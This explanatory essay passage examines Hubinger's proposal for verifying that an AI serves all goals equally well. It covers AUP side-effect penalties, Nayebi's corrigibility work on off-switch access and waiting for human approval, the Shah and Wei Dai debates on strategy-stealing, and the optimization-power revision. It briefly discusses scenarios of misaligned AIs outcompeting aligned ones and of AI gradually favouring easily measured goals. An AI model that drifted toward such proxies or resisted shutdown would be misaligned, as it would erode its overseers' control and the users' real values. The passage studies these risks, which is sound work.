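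The choice of auxiliary goal made some difference even to AUP. Turner and colleagues derived their auxiliary goal by training a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. When they used a random formula instead, side effects fell only slightly or not at all on three of the four tasks, but by 48% on the fourth.

Researchers can now estimate attainable values in much larger worlds than the original gridworlds. For most SafeLife tasks, Turner and colleagues used 100,000 steps of random exploration to produce the auxiliary goal and another million to learn its Q-values, then trained the agent for 3.9 million steps. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), extends AUP to agents that can't observe the full state of the world. The penalty compares what the agent expects after acting with what it expects after one step of inaction, and averages the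 difference over several auxiliary utilities, such as the chance that someone could still switch the agent off. Nayebi ranks this penalty below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, but above the agent's task. Nayebi also proves that the best policy in a one-round shutdown game is to wait for human approval.

Nayebi's auxiliary utilities all range from 0 to 1. This prevents large numbers from dominating the penalty, but it doesn't mean that a change of 0.1 is equally important for each utility, as a neutrality score would require. For language-model agents, Overman and Bayati compute an AUP-style penalty from the scores a group of overseers gives each action, instead of from Q-values.

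All of this work compares an action with inaction. Computing Hubinger's score would require giving the same procedure many different goals and comparing the gains, and there appears to be no published experiment that does so. A small experiment looks feasible. Experimenters could train one algorithm separately on a few dozen SafeLife goals, measure how much better each agent did than an agent that stood still, and take the standard deviation of these gains. This would test a training algorithm by its results rather than verify a procedure inside a trained model, and the experimenters would still have to choose the units. But if they included some goals that are easy to specify and some that are hard, they could find out whether the score detects the kind of favouritism that worried Hubinger.

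## Serving all goals equally well, and the 2020 revision

An AI might favour one person over another, or favour some of a single person's values over the rest. In the comments on *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger admitted that he had wavered between two notions of strategy-stealing, a confusion Wei Dai had pointed out. One is Christiano's question of whether your AI can match whatever other agents do to gain influence. The other is whether, if people copied a single AI many times and gave each copy different values to serve, some of those values would do better than others.

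### When the two meanings coincide

The neutrality score measures only how equally a single AI serves different goals, and a good score doesn't guarantee a good answer to Christiano's question. An AI might serve every goal equally well and still be much weaker than a rival's AI, in which case its users lose. Conversely, if three companies each own an AI that is excellent at the owner's business and poor at everything else, none of the AIs is neutral but no company falls behind.

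Hubinger thought the questions would have the same answer in practice, because he expected most early advanced AIs to be alike, since copying an existing system is easier than designing a new one. With nearly everyone using much the same AI, nobody would have a better system for the others to match, and changes in people's shares of influence would depend on whether the common system favoured some values over others.

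Shah disagreed in a later discussion. He expected AIs to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task. He thought alignment depended a lot on fine-tuning. Developers were already fine-tuning the language model GPT-3 for many different tasks. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning only specializes it for one of them. He didn't expect this specialization to change whether the system was trying to do what people wanted.

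This reply covers what a system tries to do but not how well it succeeds, which is what neutrality is about. Developers fine-tune a model to make it better at some tasks, so even if Hubinger was right about alignment, fine-tuned copies of one model could help their users very unequally.

Shah also asked how strategy-stealing fitted into a world of similar AIs. As he understood the assumption, every way it could fail involved misaligned AIs with a little power beating a larger coalition of aligned ones, but Hubinger had argued that aligned and misaligned AIs were unlikely to exist at the same time. Hubinger answered that he treated strategy-stealing as a requirement on a single AI. An AI that can optimize only for simple proxies fails the requirement whatever other AIs exist. He added that Christiano also expected early AIs to be similar in alignment and did not think this made strategy-stealing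 unimportant.

### Easily measured values

The outcome Hubinger feared comes from Christiano's story of how AI might go wrong gradually. Shah's survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), summarises the story as AI making society better at optimizing metrics that are easy to measure, rather than what people actually care about. The survey also includes a critique that such losses would be bounded and so not catastrophic, and notes that several others disagreed.

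An AI can contribute to this outcome while trying to do exactly what its user asks. Wei Dai was unsure whether a lack of neutrality belonged among Christiano's eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The closest was failing to align AI at all, but an AI could arguably be aligned without being neutral.

In his December 2020 revision, Hubinger gave the example of an AI that is aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in the sense that it tries to do whatever he tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants other people to be happy, his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, he might give it a lot of power and influence to increase profits without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this but have little choice,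 because Google's competitors use similar systems.

Small differences in skill could matter a lot over time. If the resources devoted to one value grow by 20% a year and those devoted to another grow by 5%, an initially even split becomes roughly 79 to 21 after ten years.

Money is useful for most values, though, so the example is less clear-cut than it looks. Pichai could spend the extra profits on improving the world. His other values are served less well if competition forces him to keep reinvesting the profits, or if the AI is so bad at improving the world that it wastes the money he gives it. A neutral AI would fix the waste, but it would help less with the competition, because a company under pressure would use even a neutral AI to increase profits.

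Hubinger assumed that the training procedures of 2020 were better at easily measured goals. Developers have since trained models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests, which probably widens the gap between easily measured goals and others. They also train models on people's ratings of answers, which extends training to tasks no program can grade. But a rating is still a measurement, and people can judge whether an answer is persuasive more easily than whether it is wise.

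### Shah's questions

Shah summarised the 2019 proposal in his newsletter on 30 October that year. He wrote that he had no strong opinion on how important it was to verify neutrality, because he was still confused about the purpose of the strategy-stealing assumption. But he thought the distribution of changes in attainable utilities was a powerful mathematical object, and that it made sense that it would have other interesting properties besides its average.

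Another commenter referred Shah to an explanation in which Wei Dai claimed that people can get most of what they really want by strategy-stealing if the assumption holds, and that making it hold is not too hard. Shah understood the claims but didn't see why they were true. He reasoned that if people can build only unaligned AI, the assumption has already failed, and if they can build aligned AI, they presumably won't deploy the unaligned kind, so there is no strategy to steal. He could imagine someone deploying an unaligned AI by mistake, or a malicious group building an AI aligned with itself, and agreed that the assumption would make this tolerable if they started with few resources. But he didn't think that was the main scenario to worry about.

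Hubinger said he didn't have that scenario in mind either. He agreed that early AIs would probably resemble one another in alignment, but thought sorting them into "aligned" and "unaligned" left out too much. He generally imagined a corrigible AI that hadn't worked out its users' values for them. If it were better at optimizing some of those values than others, it would shift resources away from the balance the users preferred.

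Shah then asked why people couldn't simply tell the AI not to over-optimize the values it understood until it had figured out the rest. This is a good question, because a corrigible AI should follow that instruction. Hubinger did not answer it in the thread. His Google example, published 14 months later, suggests two possible answers: the user may not notice the imbalance, and competition may make it impractical to hold back. The instruction would also be hard to follow, because the AI or its user would have to know how badly the AI was serving the values that are hard to measure.

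In the same comment, Shah questioned whether value-neutral optimization was a sensible concept apart from the environment in which an agent acts. Hubinger did not answer this either.

The score of the planner that looks three steps ahead depends on its environment. It was about 0.4 when one destination was two steps away and the other was five steps away, but it would be 0 if both were two steps away. An overseer who inspected the planner's algorithm could therefore establish neutrality only for a stated range of environments, and would have to know that the AI would stay within that range.

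### Goals that nothing can affect

A further objection in the comments was that the formula gives a large standard deviation, even for a procedure that everyone would call neutral, if the set of goals includes both possible and impossible ones. Any optimization procedure will help with some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but not with others, such as making as many perpetual motion machines as possible, because physics allows none.

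Suppose a procedure gains 10 for each of three ordinary goals and 0 for perpetual motion, which gives it a score of 4.3. A better procedure that gains 20 for each ordinary goal and still 0 for perpetual motion scores 8.7, so by this formula it is less neutral.

The commenter thought normalising the gains might fix this but wasn't sure how. One option is to divide each gain by the largest gain any procedure could achieve for that goal, but for perpetual motion this means dividing 0 by 0. Leaving out impossible goals would avoid the problem, if people could always recognise them. Very hard goals would still be a problem for the 2019 formula, because even an excellent procedure gains little for them.

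### Counting in bits

Hubinger's revision of 24 December 2020 replaces the value gained with optimization power, a measure he adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's version ranks possible actions by how well they serve a goal and asks what share of them do at least as well as the action taken:

opt(a*) = −log₂ P( U(a) ≥ U(a*) )

Here a* is the action taken, U is the goal's utility function, and P is the probability that an action a drawn from some base distribution p does at least as well as a*. The result is in bits, and each additional bit halves that probability. If only one in eight random actions does at least as well as the action taken, that action has 3 bits of optimization power.

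Hubinger used quantilizers to score a whole model instead of one action. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%. A q-quantilizer behaves roughly like someone who tries 1/q random actions and keeps the best. If q* is the fraction for the quantilizer that does as well as the model on a given goal, the model's optimization power for that goal is −log₂ q*.

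The revised test applies to an AI system or a training procedure, written *train*, which takes a goal and produces a model that pursues it. The procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if this number is small:

stdev({ opt_U(train(U)) : U ∈ Y })

Y is again the set of goals, which Hubinger now described as the values people might actually want their AI systems to pursue. If training produces a model in the top 1/1024 for making money, that model has 10 bits of optimization power. If it produces one only in the top 1/4 for improving the world, it has 2 bits. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 4. If both models were in the top 1/1024, the standard deviation would be 0, even if improving the world were much harder and the gains much smaller.

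Using ranks also removes most of the trouble with units. Doubling every number in one goal's utility function doesn't change the order of the actions or which quantilizer matches the model. Nobody has to decide how much a gain in friendship is worth in money, because the formula compares each model only with other ways of pursuing the same goal.

Unlike the 2019 formula, the revision cannot distinguish a procedure that harms a goal from one that does nothing for it. A model that does worse than random for some goal gets 0 bits, the same as a model that does exactly as well as random, because even a quantilizer that picks from all actions does at least as well as either.

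### Which fraction, and which goals

Hubinger's text defines q* as the smallest fraction for which the quantilizer is at least as good as the model, but his reasoning requires the largest. A quantilizer becomes more selective as q shrinks, so if picking from the top quarter is good enough to match a model, picking from the top eighth or the top millionth is too, and there is no smallest fraction. The largest fraction that still matches the model, one quarter in this example, gives the sensible answer of 2 bits.

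With that correction, the perpetual motion objection applies again. All actions do equally well at producing perpetual motion machines, so a quantilizer that picks from all of them does as well as any model. q* is therefore 1, and every system has 0 bits for that goal. If a system has 10 bits for each of three ordinary goals, including this 0 gives a standard deviation of 4.3, as before.

In a footnote, Hubinger defends the proposal by noting that goals whose utility is flat over large regions cause trouble and adding a condition to rule them out. For every goal in Y, a more selective quantilizer must do strictly better than a less selective one. Perpetual motion fails this condition, so it can't be in Y. This meets the objection by excluding these goals, without improving how the measure handles them.

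The condition excludes many ordinary goals as well. Suppose a robot on an open board makes five moves, each in one of four directions, and the base distribution treats every sequence as equally likely. Its goal is to reach a destination in a straight line from its start as early as possible. If the destination is two steps away, 1/16 of the sequences get there in the shortest time, so a perfect planner has 4 bits. If it is five steps away, only 1/1024 of them do, and a perfect planner has 10 bits. The standard deviation is 3, although no planner could do better for either goal. Hubinger wrote that reaching a given top percentage should be equally easy however difficult the goal is. That holds only while a smaller top percentage would contain better results, and for the near destination all sequences in the top 1/16 do equally well.

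### The universal prior

These numbers depend on the base distribution p. For a general measure, Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives more weight to policies that a short computer program can describe. More complex policies would then take more optimization power to find, which he considered a nice property. But this choice conflicts with the condition in his footnote. A universal prior gives every policy some weight, so if a goal has a best policy, a sufficiently selective quantilizer always picks it, and being more selective can't improve the result.

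One commenter raised a different problem, that complex goals take longer to describe. Suppose a general planner works equally well for every goal, but its program has to contain a description of the goal. If the planner takes 100 bits, the whole program takes 120 bits for a goal described in 20 bits and 300 bits for a goal described in 200. Any better program would probably have to contain the description too, so programs that do well at the complex goal are much rarer under the universal prior. The planner would therefore have roughly 120 bits of optimization power for the simple goal and 300 for the complex one, a standard deviation of 90, although it plans equally well for both. The commenter suggested correcting for the goal's description length, and Hubinger agreed.

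The correction matters for the favouritism Hubinger had in mind because values that are hard to specify tend to have long descriptions. Without the correction, the measure would give a system extra credit for those values and might fail to show that the system served them poorly.

Someone else asked whether the correction meant adding the goal's complexity to the optimization power, and doubted that the correction was desirable at all. The first commenter's reasoning implies subtracting the complexity, which leaves 100 bits for each goal in the example. The doubt is harder to dismiss, because an algorithm with one goal fixed in its code isn't really compatible with strategy-stealing, even if a programmer could easily make it compatible. Perhaps the definition should reflect that difference.

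Another commenter suggested treating the size of the change needed to retarget a system as a separate quantity. On this view, a system is compatible with strategy-stealing if people can retarget it to a wide range of goals and it has the same optimization power for each. A system that a user can redirect with a sentence might score the same on Hubinger's measure as one that needs months of retraining. The difference would matter to anyone trying to match a competitor quickly.

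The oddest objection was to the universal prior itself. If someone in a very simple universe writes a policy in a prominent place, a short program can describe that policy by simulating the universe and reading the text. The policy then counts as simple even if it is trillions of pages of code long, and following it takes little optimization power.

Nobody can compute a universal prior exactly, so an experimenter would have to choose something simpler, such as random moves or the policies of other trained models. That choice could change the result a great deal. A model in the top 1/1024 of random policies might be only in the top 1/4 of trained ones. If the trained models were already better at making money than at improving the world, a new model with the same bias could look neutral compared with them.
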